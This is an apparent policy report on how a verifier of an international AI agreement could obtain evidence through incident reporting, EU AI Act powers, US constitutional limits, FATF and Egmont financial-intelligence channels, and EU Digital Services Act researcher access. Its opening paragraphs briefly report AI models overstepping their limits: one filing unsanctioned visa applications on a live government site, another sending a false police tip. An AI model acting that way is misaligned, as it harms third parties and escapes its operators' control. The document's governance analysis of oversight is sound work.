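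The executive branch has started collecting reports without a statute. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling them. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's controls (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

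Incident reports may not cover what a verifier is looking for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as an event that did or could have caused harm, and a banned agent that does what its operator wants may cause no incident. Moran's categories of dangerous capability are closer to what a verifier needs, and one checking a halt to AI research would want every report about automated research. But developers write these reports, and a developer that is breaking the agreement has a strong incentive not to disclose it.

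### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission can demand information from some AI developers without waiting for them to report it. Article 91 of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission can request the documentation these providers must keep, and any further information it needs to assess whether they comply with the Act. It must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.

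Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts and require access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained the power to enforce these articles on 2 August 2026 and sent its first binding requests that month.

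A verifier could copy this approach to inspect a known laboratory, but it is much less suited to finding a hidden one. Both articles cover the provider of the model, so the Commission cannot use them to get log-in records from the code-hosting site or payment records from the shell companies' banks. It can obtain even the provider's own customer logs only if they help show whether the provider is meeting its obligations. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a program that never offers its model in the EU would generally fall outside these powers.

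### Mandated reporting and mandated searching

A US law requiring AI companies to report their users would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, examines the statute on child sexual abuse material, 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, as a possible precedent. Online services that know of such material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house, but they have no duty to look for it.

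This distinction has protected the statute in court. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, so a company that searches its own service on its own initiative does not violate it. If the government requires or sufficiently encourages the search, the company may become its agent. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a man convicted over the sexual exploitation of children argued that Yahoo and Facebook had searched his accounts on the government's behalf. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". Yahoo had begun its inquiry after a money-transfer company alerted it to suspicious accounts. A verifier would need this kind of link between payments and platform accounts, which the two private companies made voluntarily in this case.

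Banks must monitor their customers, but *Miller* makes that duty easier to defend. Conversations with an AI system may be different. In *Carpenter* (2018), the Supreme Court declined by five votes to four to extend *Miller* to 127 days of phone-location records that the FBI had obtained about a robbery suspect. It held that the government generally needs a warrant for such data. De Mello Barreto draws three questions from the decision: how revealing the data are, how broad their reach is, and whether people can avoid generating them.

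On the first question, conversations with a chatbot can expose intimate thoughts directly, while location data only allow inferences about them. The reach of AI services is also growing fast. Users have the weakest case on the third question because they still choose to type each query, but that could change as AI becomes part of ordinary work software. De Mello Barreto concludes that blanket monitoring could be constitutionally suspect even if courts do not prohibit record-keeping altogether. The March 2025 analysis predates the Supreme Court's review of *Chatrie v. United States*, which concerns a warrant that made Google search for phones near a robbery. *Chatrie* also involves location records, so it applies to AI conversations only by analogy.

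The constitutional difficulty is greatest for content, such as prompts. The name on an account and its invoices are much like the records in *Miller*. In the invented case, a verifier could use the name and invoices to connect the endpoint to one of the shell companies without anyone reading a prompt.

### Companies that prefer not to know

A company that has to report only what it discovers has a reason to discover less. De Mello Barreto compares this with encryption. Meta can report abuse images on public Facebook pages but cannot see them in WhatsApp messages, which it encrypts by default. AI companies could similarly move models onto users' own devices, or eventually use techniques that let a model compute on data the companies cannot read.

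Companies can also report late unintentionally. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. The seven-day deadline in Moran's bill would have begun only in September. Hoefer also says that a candid report gives plaintiffs and prosecutors an exact record of what a company knew and when. Moran's limits on using reports as evidence address this concern, but they don't make companies look harder for incidents.

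One remedy is to require record-keeping instead of searches. De Mello Barreto suggests that AI providers keep certain records of users' interactions, as banks do under the arrangement upheld in *Shultz*. The government would need legal process to see them. Automated systems could flag only predefined signs of catastrophic misuse. The law could forbid bulk transfers of unflagged conversations, require deletion after a fixed period and bar the use of the data for other crimes. An oversight board could monitor whether the system expands, and users could sue over improper access.

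Export control offers a tougher approach. Avellar and Grunewald explain that, under BIS guidance, an exporter may not "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information, and warning signs create a duty to ask questions. This works well for checking who a customer is. But if the government applied the same duty to the content of conversations, it would come close to ordering a search, and the reasoning in *Rosenow* would no longer protect the law. Record-keeping is therefore the safer basis for a verifier's access, because the logs still exist when an investigator has a name to look up. But the restriction on using data for purposes unrelated to catastrophic harm would also exclude a verifier unless the legislature listed treaty compliance as a permitted purpose.

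### Can the receiving agency pass reports abroad?

None of these laws or proposals names an international AI body as a recipient. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Secretary share reports with other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement, but it defines an agency as an authority of the US government. The voluntary federal practices create channels to three American agencies. The 2021 order behind the cloud-customer rule required limits on third parties' access to customer information, except where the order and other law allowed it. The FRONTIER Act's register would be easier to use because it would be public.

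Article 78 of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in countries outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. An international inspectorate is not a country's regulator, so the EU would need to amend the Act or conclude a separate agreement providing a legal basis for sharing information with the inspectorate.

Section 2258A goes furthest, requiring the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children to make reports available to law enforcement. Eligible agencies include foreign police forces that the Attorney General has designated or that have an established relationship with the FBI, US immigration investigators or Interpol. Congress could set up a similar clearing house for AI reports and add the verifier to its list of recipients. The child-abuse system has an advantage because nearly every country treats the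 conduct as a crime. Without a comparably clear offence, staff at an AI clearing house would have to decide for themselves which reports concerned the agreement.

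## The FATF and the Egmont Group: how financial intelligence crosses borders

FinCEN can share some of its information with its foreign counterparts under rules shaped by two organisations. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), based in Paris, writes the international standards against money laundering and publicly grades countries on how well they apply them. It does not handle bank reports or transaction data. The Egmont Group is an association of national financial intelligence units (FIUs) that send each other information from bank reports over its secure network. A verifier looking for a payment record would therefore need the Egmont Group's members. The FATF might be useful as a model for making countries collect and share records.

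### Recommendations 29 and 40

The G7 countries founded the FATF in 1989, and it now has 40 members, including the United States and China. Its 40 standards are called Recommendations. Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil (2026), in *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders*, class them as soft law, since no treaty makes them binding, but say that the FATF's monitoring gives them great influence over national legislation. The FATF added terrorist financing to its work after September 2001, and later the financing of weapons of mass destruction. It could in principle take on another subject if its members agreed.

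Under Recommendation 29, every country should set up a financial intelligence unit (FIU). *Recommendation 29*, as published by the FATF's Caribbean sister body, CFATF, requires that the FIU be able to demand more information from the firms that report to it and have timely access to financial, administrative and police records. The FIU must decide for itself what to analyse and pass on, free of political interference, and should apply to join the Egmont Group.

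Recommendation 40 covers cooperation between authorities in different countries. According to CFATF's *Recommendation 40*, an authority should be able to make inquiries for a foreign counterpart and share whatever it could have obtained for a case of its own. The recipient may use the information only for the purpose for which it was requested, unless the sender agrees to other uses.

The duty covers money laundering, terrorist financing and "associated predicate offences", the crimes that produce the money to be laundered. Proliferation financing is not on this list, although other Recommendations deal with it. A payment for nuclear parts is therefore covered only if it is connected with one of the listed crimes. The same limit would apply to payments that a verifier of an AI agreement wanted to trace.

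### How the FATF grades a country

The main instrument is the mutual evaluation. Experts from other countries read a government's laws, visit its agencies and banks, and draft a report for the plenary, the FATF's decision-making meeting. They grade technical compliance (whether the law contains what each Recommendation requires) and effectiveness (whether the system achieves eleven intended results, such as investigators using financial intelligence). Countries generally score better on their laws than on their results. In the least developed countries, 84 per cent of the results assessed received the lowest grade, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. The plenary covered in that article, held in October 2026, also adopted evaluations of the United States and Mexico, for publication in December.

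The FATF may put a country with serious failings on one of two lists. Countries on the grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", have promised to carry out an action plan by agreed dates. The black list is for countries with worse failings. It currently names Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to have banks make extra checks on business with Myanmar.

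Côte d'Ivoire shows how the grey list is supposed to work. The FATF listed it in October 2024 after finding weak detection of illicit payments. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports that the government improved access to information on company ownership, cooperated more with foreign investigators and brought more prosecutions. Inspectors then visited to check that the changes were real, and the FATF removed the country from the list in October 2026.

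The FATF's grey list puts pressure on a country because banks and investors decide for themselves that the country has become riskier or more expensive to deal with. Listing carries no fine. It also does not oblige American banks to make extra checks on every customer connected with a listed country, because their duties come from domestic law.

### What a listing costs

In a 2021 working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, and foreign direct investment inflows by 3.0 per cent of GDP. The paper covers 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Countries with weak financial controls often have other problems that put investors off, so the paper uses a machine-learning method to select control variables from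 a large set of economic and political variables.

Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki had found a smaller effect in a 2016 paper for the Center for Global Development. They counted international payment messages sent through SWIFT, the network that connects banks. Grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change, and there was only limited evidence of an effect on trade or other flows. The two studies measure different things, so they do not directly contradict each other. Still, the IMF estimate is very large for a list that imposes no sanctions, and the method behind it can control only for variables in the data. Listing probably has some economic cost, but its size is uncertain.

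The effect on governments' behaviour is more important for a verifier. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that countries listed by the FATF were quicker than others to make terrorist financing a crime, and that the effect was stronger in countries that relied more on international lending.

### A request from one FIU to another

The Egmont Group, whose founders met in Brussels in 1995, had grown from 13 FIUs to 182 by July 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2026). Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange* gives a later figure of 186. In 2024 members sent each other 22,625 requests for information and made 106,736 "spontaneous disclosures", in which an FIU sends a foreign authority information it did not request. They also received 22.6 million reports of suspicion from banks and other firms that year, or about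 1,000 for every request they sent each other. The totals vary with the number of FIUs that answer the annual survey.

Suppose FinCEN has a SAR on the first shell company in the invented case and notices transfers to the second, which banks in Singapore. FinCEN suspects fraud, which is a recognised reason to request information under the Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025). These principles are binding on members.

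Both FIUs must be members, and both must have the legal power to exchange information with all other members. If national law also requires a memorandum of understanding between them, they must sign one without delay. FinCEN then describes the case, its link to Singapore, the reason for the request and the intended use of the answer. It should ask only for what it needs and explain why it needs records covering a long period. If it writes to several countries at once, it must explain what connects them. The Egmont Group (2025) advises FIUs to avoid "fishing expeditions".

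The request travels over the Egmont Secure Web, the group's encrypted network, or an equally secure channel. Singapore's FIU searches its own database and can, if national law allows, question the bank as it would in a domestic case. The rules encourage it to send at least an interim answer within 30 business days. Launderers work much faster, and the FATF's president told reporters in October 2026 that in Thailand stolen money could leave the financial system within three to five minutes. For a verifier studying a program that has run for months, the wait may be acceptable if the bank keeps its records.

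Reciprocity runs through the whole procedure. An FIU should share what the FATF standards require it to have. It need share anything else it can obtain only with an FIU that would do the same in return. Singapore's FIU could refuse the request if:

- FinCEN could not keep the information safe;
- FinCEN had itself been refusing or neglecting Singapore's requests;
- an answer would impede an investigation or court case already under way in Singapore.

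A foreign financial intelligence unit that receives a request from FinCEN should not refuse it on the grounds that the case also involves tax, that banks owe their customers secrecy, or that FinCEN is an administrative office rather than a police force. It must give reasons for any refusal.

FinCEN may use the answer for its own analysis but needs Singapore's prior consent to give it to anyone else or use it for a new purpose. Singapore should normally consent, and unless it explicitly refuses, FinCEN may assume consent to disclosure to the authorities named in the request. Singapore may withhold consent on four grounds, the first being that the new use falls outside the scope of its money-laundering law. This ground is another form of purpose limitation, and it would apply to nearly anything FinCEN wanted to send to an AI verifier.

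An FIU that breaks these rules can lose access to the network. AMLP Forum's *Egmont Group Issues Statement on FIU Colombia* reports that the Egmont Group suspended Colombia's FIU from the Secure Web after an unauthorised disclosure of another member's information. The FIU was suspended even though it was President Gustavo Petro who had described payments for the Pegasus spyware, in a televised speech in 2024. States would fear the same kind of leak from a verifier, whose governing council would include their rivals.

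### Could a verifier join?

A verifier could not become a member of the Egmont Group, because it is not a national centre that receives reports of suspicious transactions. It might become an observer, like Interpol and the World Bank. Under the group's charter (Egmont Group, 2025), an observer must be a non-profit governmental or intergovernmental body with a stated role in fighting money laundering or terrorist financing. A treaty could give the verifier such a role, but observer status would bring it little, because observers attend meetings without a vote and can see confidential papers only case by case. The charter allows "specific access" to the Secure Web, but the duty to exchange information applies between FIUs.

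Recommendation 40 also lets authorities that are not counterparts exchange information through one or more intermediaries, as long as the authority that starts the request always makes clear on whose behalf it is asking and why. A verifier could ask a member state's ministry, which would ask its FIU, which would ask the FIU abroad. Each government in the chain could attach conditions or stop the request. The request would still have to concern money laundering, a predicate offence or terrorist financing.

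If enough states made running a banned agent a predicate offence, the existing channel could carry requests about it without any change to the Egmont Group's rules. The verifier would receive leads through friendly governments instead of holding data itself. This is probably the easiest way to connect an AI agreement to financial intelligence, but it depends on the FIU that receives the request being honest. In November 2025 the Egmont Group made 18 requirements of FIU independence binding and gave members three years to meet them. In version B of the invented case, the FIU that answers the request belongs to the government that may be running the program. An independent FIU might still reply truthfully, but a government running a secret program would have good reason not to allow its FIU that independence.

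### Russia's suspension

The FATF suspended Russia on 24 February 2023, a year after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia can no longer attend meetings or read documents reserved for members. According to Debevoise's *FATF Suspends the Russian Federation's Membership* (2023), it also has no say in FATF processes except on whether it has corrected its failings. Russia must still apply the standards and pay its contributions, and it still belongs to the FATF's wider Global Network, which includes regional bodies.

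The FATF did not put Russia on either list, although it grey-listed South Africa and Nigeria on the day of the suspension, as BusinessLIVE's *The JSE weakened the most in five months* (2023) reports. Ukraine has since pressed for a blacklisting. In 2024 the FATF warned of proliferation financing and cyberattacks in connection with Russia, and called on all countries to remain vigilant, but Russia was still on neither list after the plenary of October 2026. *FATF avoids putting Russia on its penalty lists*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, quotes the French economist Jacques Sapir as saying that blacklisting Russia would make the FATF fall apart. That claim suits the agency's audience, but the FATF does take decisions by consensus, and a listing would need the agreement of members that have kept close ties with Moscow.

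The suspension did not cut the channel between FIUs. Russia's FIU, Rosfinmonitoring, still appears on the Egmont Group's list of members, so in principle other FIUs can send it requests and receive answers. Rosfinmonitoring says that the suspension places no obligations or restrictions on banks in Russia or abroad, and that it is expanding cooperation with interested countries. The Egmont Group publishes worldwide totals of requests, which do not show how many still pass between Russia and Western countries. The rules allow an FIU to refuse a request when it doubts that the other side will protect the information, and many Western FIUs would have that doubt.

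An AI agreement would have to deal with major powers. The FATF has excluded a major power from its meetings, but it has not shown that it can use its strongest penalty against such a state.

### Matching records without disclosing them

Privacy law makes FIUs reluctant to send lists of names abroad, since most people in their files have not been convicted of anything. Hit/no-hit matching is one way to address this concern. The EU's version is a tool on FIU.net, the network that links member states' FIUs. An FIU converts the names and birth dates of people it is interested in into a coded filter and sends the filter to other FIUs, which run their own records through it. A hit suggests that both FIUs have records on the same person, and one of them then makes an ordinary request for the details. Since 2015, EU law has required FIUs to use technology that lets them match data in this way.

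*Enhanced Exchange of Information in Financial Investigations* (Geelhoed and Hoving, 2021) studies FCInet, a separate system in which tax and financial-crime investigators send each other filters without waiting for a request. Unlike an ordinary Egmont request, this can reveal connections that neither side would have thought to ask about.

A Bloom filter, one common type, is a long row of bits that all start at 0. The sender uses several formulas to convert each listed person's name and birth date into positions in the row, then changes the bits there to 1. The receiver applies the same formulas to a person in its own records. If any of the resulting positions contains a 0, the person is not on the sender's list. If they all contain a 1, the person is probably on it, but other entries may have set those bits by chance.

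The chance of a false match is about (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k for a filter with m bits, n entries and k formulas. At 10 bits per entry and seven formulas this is 0.8 per cent, so an FIU that checks a million people who are not on the list gets about 8,000 false matches. At 20 bits per entry and 14 formulas it gets about 70. Some inaccuracy protects privacy, because a match then doesn't prove that a particular person is on the list. But anyone who has the filter and the formulas can test any name, and a more accurate filter gives them more reliable answers.

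This is a serious weakness for a verifier. If it sent a filter of suspected shell companies to every FIU, a government running a covert program could test its own companies' names against it and learn whether the verifier had noticed them. The verifier would be safer asking governments for filters of their records and doing the matching itself, but a dishonest government could then leave out the relevant companies.

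Coding the names did not remove the need for a legal basis either. Europol, the EU's police agency, ran FIU.net from 2016. In December 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, decided that this role was unlawful, because Europol may process data only on certain categories of people, such as suspects, and FIU files include many others. The European Commission, which had reported in 2019 that repeated technical faults made FIU.net cumbersome, took over the network in 2021. The Egmont Group was still developing its own matching system for the Secure Web as of its last annual report.

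Matching of this kind finds people who are already in two databases. In Project Aurora, the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, looked for laundering schemes that no single bank could see. The first results appeared in 2023. The team generated artificial payment data for several countries and planted known types of laundering scheme in it. It then compared monitoring by each bank alone with joint monitoring at national and international level, using privacy techniques that let software analyse the combined data without exposing customers' details. Some of the models analysed the network of payments between accounts instead of each account separately. Joint monitoring detected up to three times as many complex schemes and reduced false alarms by up to 80 per cent.

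Those are the best results from an artificial test. The designers knew what the laundering looked like because they had added it to the data themselves, and real banks have messier data and conflicting legal duties. Aurora's idea suits the invented case well because the two shell companies use different banks. However, the models have to be trained on examples, and investigators have no examples of a covert program that breaks an AI agreement.

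### Proposals for an FATF for AI

Several researchers have suggested copying the FATF's method of grading countries. The most detailed proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), calls for states to create an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, leaving national regulators to supervise the companies. Countries with leading laboratories might accept this more easily than foreign inspectors, who could take trade secrets home. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to monitor firms for them.

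Participating states would enforce the system through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. A state might have to write both measures into its law to keep its certificate. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual problem with international penalties, where each state hopes that others will bear the cost, because states would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

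In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Var Shankar of the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit, suggested a looser arrangement. The G7's voluntary code for AI developers could spread as the FATF's standards did, from a few rich countries to most of the world, with regional bodies adapting the rules. AI safety institutes, the government offices that test advanced models, would cooperate as FIUs do. The comparison leaves out that FIUs can cooperate because the law obliges banks to report to them. The British institute, for example, tests models by agreement with their developers, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, so it has far less to exchange.

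The FATF's grading would carry over fairly well to AI. Evaluators could check whether a country has banned the AI systems it agreed to ban, whether cloud providers must keep customer records, whether an agency can demand them, and whether it answers foreign requests. The action plan would also transfer, because it gives a government a deadline and a way to regain good standing. A small group of countries could begin without waiting for a universal treaty, as the G7 did in 1989 and as Trager and colleagues recommend.

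None of this would show a verifier whether a particular program exists. A mutual evaluation assesses a country's system, and a country can score well while a laundering network operates inside it. That is tolerable for money laundering, where the aim is to reduce a common crime. But a state that has given up a dangerous technology wants to know whether its rival has broken the ban, and certifying the rival's legislation does little to settle that. Trager and colleagues also exclude AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence use, so a certified country could lawfully run the kind of program its rivals fear most. The process is also slow. Côte d'Ivoire took two years to leave the grey list, and a violator could gain a large lead in that time.

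Pavlidis and colleagues raise a problem that any system modelled on this one would share. Banks increasingly rely on software that combines data from several countries to decide first whether someone is suspicious. That person may not be able to find out who formed the suspicion or in which country to challenge it, and the secrecy of reports makes this harder. Programs that share records about AI users would affect people who have committed no crime in any country, so these programs would need a complaints procedure from the start.

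The biggest difference is the penalty. The FATF's lists work because countries need foreign banks, and the countries that need them most tend to be small or poor. Iran and North Korea have remained on the black list for years without meeting the FATF's demands. Shankar recognises that AI has no exact equivalent to cutting off money, and suggests limiting access to advanced models or the cloud services that run them. He says the G7 would first have to align its policies on AI and data protection.

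Trager and colleagues' import ban would be hard to apply because a customs officer cannot see whether an engineer in an uncertified country used a forbidden model to design a pump. A payment, by contrast, shows which bank sent it. Refusing to supply chips is more practical than an import ban, since few companies can make the most advanced ones. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this advantage is shrinking as production spreads, and that metering devices built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread. Chips that a country already has would also keep working after it was listed, whereas losing foreign banking partners disrupts a country's payments immediately.

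Later proposals have mostly focused on hardware rather than finance. One described in the same survey, by the researcher Haydn Belfield, combines national rules based on computing power with an agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate and a treaty on secure chips. Such a treaty could restrain a country that still has to import its chips. But the United States and China, whose compliance would matter most, are also the countries best able to manage without each other's approval. Both are FATF members, and a consensus there to list either of them is hard to imagine.

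## Researcher access to platform data under the EU Digital Services Act

Financial intelligence units would be little help with the code-hosting site and the social network where the invented program runs its 400 accounts, because online platforms do not normally report to them. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 offers another way to get such records, because it requires the largest online services to give data to regulators and, on strict conditions, to researchers, even when nobody suspects a crime. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers previously depended on a platform's goodwill or on personal contacts.

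### Three ways to get data

Article 40 of the Act has separate rules for regulators, approved researchers and public data.

Article 40(1) lets the European Commission and the Digital Services Coordinator (the national authority appointed to apply the DSA) of the country where a platform has its EU base demand data from that platform. Both may request only the data they need to check compliance with the DSA, and Article 40(2) forbids them to use it for anything else.

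Article 40(4) covers non-public data, such as the list of videos a platform has recommended to each user. A coordinator first approves the applicant as a vetted researcher, then sends the platform a "reasoned request". The platform must comply with the request unless it persuades the coordinator to change it.

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts. Researchers who request this data need not belong to a research institution, according to the *FAQs* (2025) of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a Commission research centre. They must be independent from commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and use it only to study systemic risks in the EU, the DSA's term for broad social harms that arise from a service's design or use. They apply directly to the platform, which judges the application.

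### Which services must comply

Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission designates each service by name. Erkul Dayanc (2026), in *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*, counts 28 services after the August 2026 designations. Foreign ownership does not exempt a service. The official list, which the Commission updated in November 2026, includes the Chinese-owned shop AliExpress, with 104.3 million users.

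Under the DSA, a service is an online platform only if it spreads its users' content to the public. A cloud provider that rents out servers does not do this, so it falls outside Article 40 whatever its size. A code-hosting site with public projects could qualify, but the Commission has designated none. In 2025, *Regulating pressing systemic risks* listed designated services including TikTok, Wikipedia, the fashion shop Zalando and Microsoft's search engine Bing, but not GitHub, Microsoft's large code-hosting site.

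AI assistants began to come under these rules in 2026. In a press release of 31 August, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine because it answers users' queries, including by searching the web, and gave it until January 2027 to comply. ChatGPT's declared EU user count was 159.1 million (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). In the conference notes *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) calls the classification odd and attributes it to the DSA's lack of a category for AI services. An assistant that cannot search the web might therefore escape designation.

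The program in the invented case calls a model endpoint instead of using an assistant through a website. The designation of ChatGPT probably does not extend to endpoints, which companies sell separately to software developers. In version A, Article 40 would therefore cover at most the social network, and only if that network is large enough. In version B, it would cover nothing, because domestic services behind a closed national internet do not have 45 million users in the EU.

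### The seven conditions

An applicant for non-public data must meet the seven conditions in Article 40(8). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which supplies the technical details of the DSA, sets out the evidence coordinators should look for. A verifier applying in its own name could easily meet some of the conditions but would find others nearly impossible.

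| Condition | Evidence | Position of a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organisation | Employment contract or other legal link | Doubtful, because its main job is inspection |
| Independence from commercial interests | Declaration covering the specific project | Easy, unless it borrows staff from AI companies |
| Disclosure of funding | Funder, amount, type and duration | Easy |
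| Data security, confidentiality and privacy | Analysis of the risks, planned safeguards, legal basis under privacy law | Achievable with money and trained staff |
| Necessary and proportionate data and time frame | Reasons for needing these data and not using other sources | Depends on how much it asks for |
| Research into systemic risks in the EU, or into measures against them | Description of the planned research | Very difficult if it wants to check a treaty |
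| Free publication of results | Written commitment | Conflicts with confidential inspections |

The delegated act gives examples of data that researchers can request, including profile information, networks of contacts, records of what each user saw and responded to, the results of internal tests, and archives of moderated content and accounts. It does not mention log-in times or network addresses, which would connect the 400 accounts to rented servers. But *Article 40 DSA*, a guide by the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, says that researchers may ask for any type of data if they meet the conditions. Platforms must also publish catalogues of the data they hold, but these do not limit what researchers may request.

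The coordinator can have the platform send the data to the researcher, or require a "secure processing environment", a closed system where researchers can analyse data but cannot take them away. The platform or an outside company may run this system. The operator must give each researcher an individual log-in and keep records of their access.

### From application to data

Researchers apply through the Commission's online portal. They can send the application to the coordinator in their own country or in the country where the platform has its EU base. The coordinator in the platform's country always makes the decision, and for most platforms this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Each application covers a single platform.

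The deciding coordinator has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to issue a reasoned request or explain why it cannot. It may take longer if it gives reasons, for example when sharing the data might endanger the security of the EU. The request sets the start and end dates for access. If personal data would leave the EU, the request must also address the legal mechanism for the transfer.

The platform then has 15 days to ask for an amendment, on only two grounds. It can argue that it does not have access to the data, perhaps because they do not exist or because encryption prevents it from reading them. It can also argue that sharing them would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. Commercial interests do not justify an automatic refusal, though they may lead to stricter conditions of access.

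The coordinator has 15 days to decide on the amendment. A platform that disagrees has five working days to propose mediation, at its own expense. The two sides then have 20 working days to choose a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last up to another 40 working days. The coordinator does not have to take part, and its decision stands if mediation fails. The platform can also go to court at any point.

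If each step takes the maximum time, about 33 weeks pass between the application and the end of mediation. A covert program could replace all its accounts in that time. The platform might also have deleted the old log-in records, which would give it a valid reason to ask for an amendment.

### The first year

The portal opened on 28 October 2025, and a team of two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities applied the same day. They wanted to study how paid political content on TikTok had affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. They requested public posts that TikTok's research tools did not deliver reliably, and non-public data such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines. They applied through the Dutch coordinator, and the Irish coordinator refused the request on 19 February 2026.

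Two members of the team, Goanta and Iamnitchi, describe the refusal in *If at first you don't succeed*. The application failed on five of the seven points. The team worked full-time at universities but had not proved that they were researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They had also not shown enough about their commercial independence, their security measures, why they needed the data and the time frame, or what they would publish. The Dutch coordinator's assessment was a non-binding opinion.

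Goanta and Iamnitchi say they treated their application for platform data like a grant application, when it is a legal procedure that a platform can challenge in court. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the beginning. Two members of the team had already taken part in a European Research Council pilot on how Article 40 would work, but Goanta and Iamnitchi acknowledge that the team applied before the regulators had published much guidance.

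The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for data from social media platforms. The applications covered subjects including illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reports that a Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access, but that national regulators were getting closer to granting it.

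Four months later, on 16 September 2026, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference in Hamburg that coordinators had still not approved a single application for non-public data. She said they question applicants over several rounds before they consider approval. Bruns, whose notes are the source for her remarks, does not give a newer number of applications. Without any approvals, there is no evidence of how platforms respond to a reasoned request or how often they would go to court.

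### Enforcement over researcher access

The Commission has opened proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok, partly over suspected failures to give researchers access to public data. In June 2025 it made AliExpress's promises to improve binding. In October 2025 it provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had broken the rules. None of these findings concerned non-public data.

The case against X has gone furthest. The Commission published provisional findings in July 2024 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. According to *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026), the December decision was the first non-compliance decision under the DSA, and one of its three findings was that X had made it unduly difficult for researchers to get public data.

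In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct this. According to Pala (2026), *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches*, X promised to give eligible researchers free access through its programming interface and to improve how it screens applications. It also promised to change its terms of service to make clear that these researchers may scrape public posts (collect them automatically from the website). The European Board for Digital Services, in which the national coordinators sit, had called the original plan "overall inadequate". *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* (The Brussels Times) reports that the Commission clarified several points after the Board's opinion. X has six months to carry out the plan, and an independent auditor will then examine the results.

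Samuel doubts that the changes will last, and suspects that X may have made its promises only to avoid daily fines. He cites a tracker in which researchers share their correspondence with platforms. X had not given direct access to any of the applicants in it, and had rejected some and sent others repeated questions without result. The tracker includes only researchers who chose to share their emails, so it may overstate the problem, but the Commission's decision is also evidence of it.

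If X meets its deadline, it will have corrected its practices two and a half years after the provisional findings in the dispute over access to its public posts. A verifier would normally want less visible and more sensitive data, which platforms would have stronger reasons to resist sharing.

### Could a verifier apply in its own name?

The DSA takes its definition of a research organisation from the EU's 2019 copyright directive. The definition covers universities, research institutes and other bodies whose primary goal is scientific research, or teaching that includes research. The Irish guide says that it may also cover civil society organisations that do scientific research to support a public interest mission. A verifier could set up a research institute anywhere, because Seiling and colleagues find that access is open in principle to qualified researchers worldwide. But an institute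 whose main purpose was to supply inspectors with evidence would have difficulty meeting the definition.

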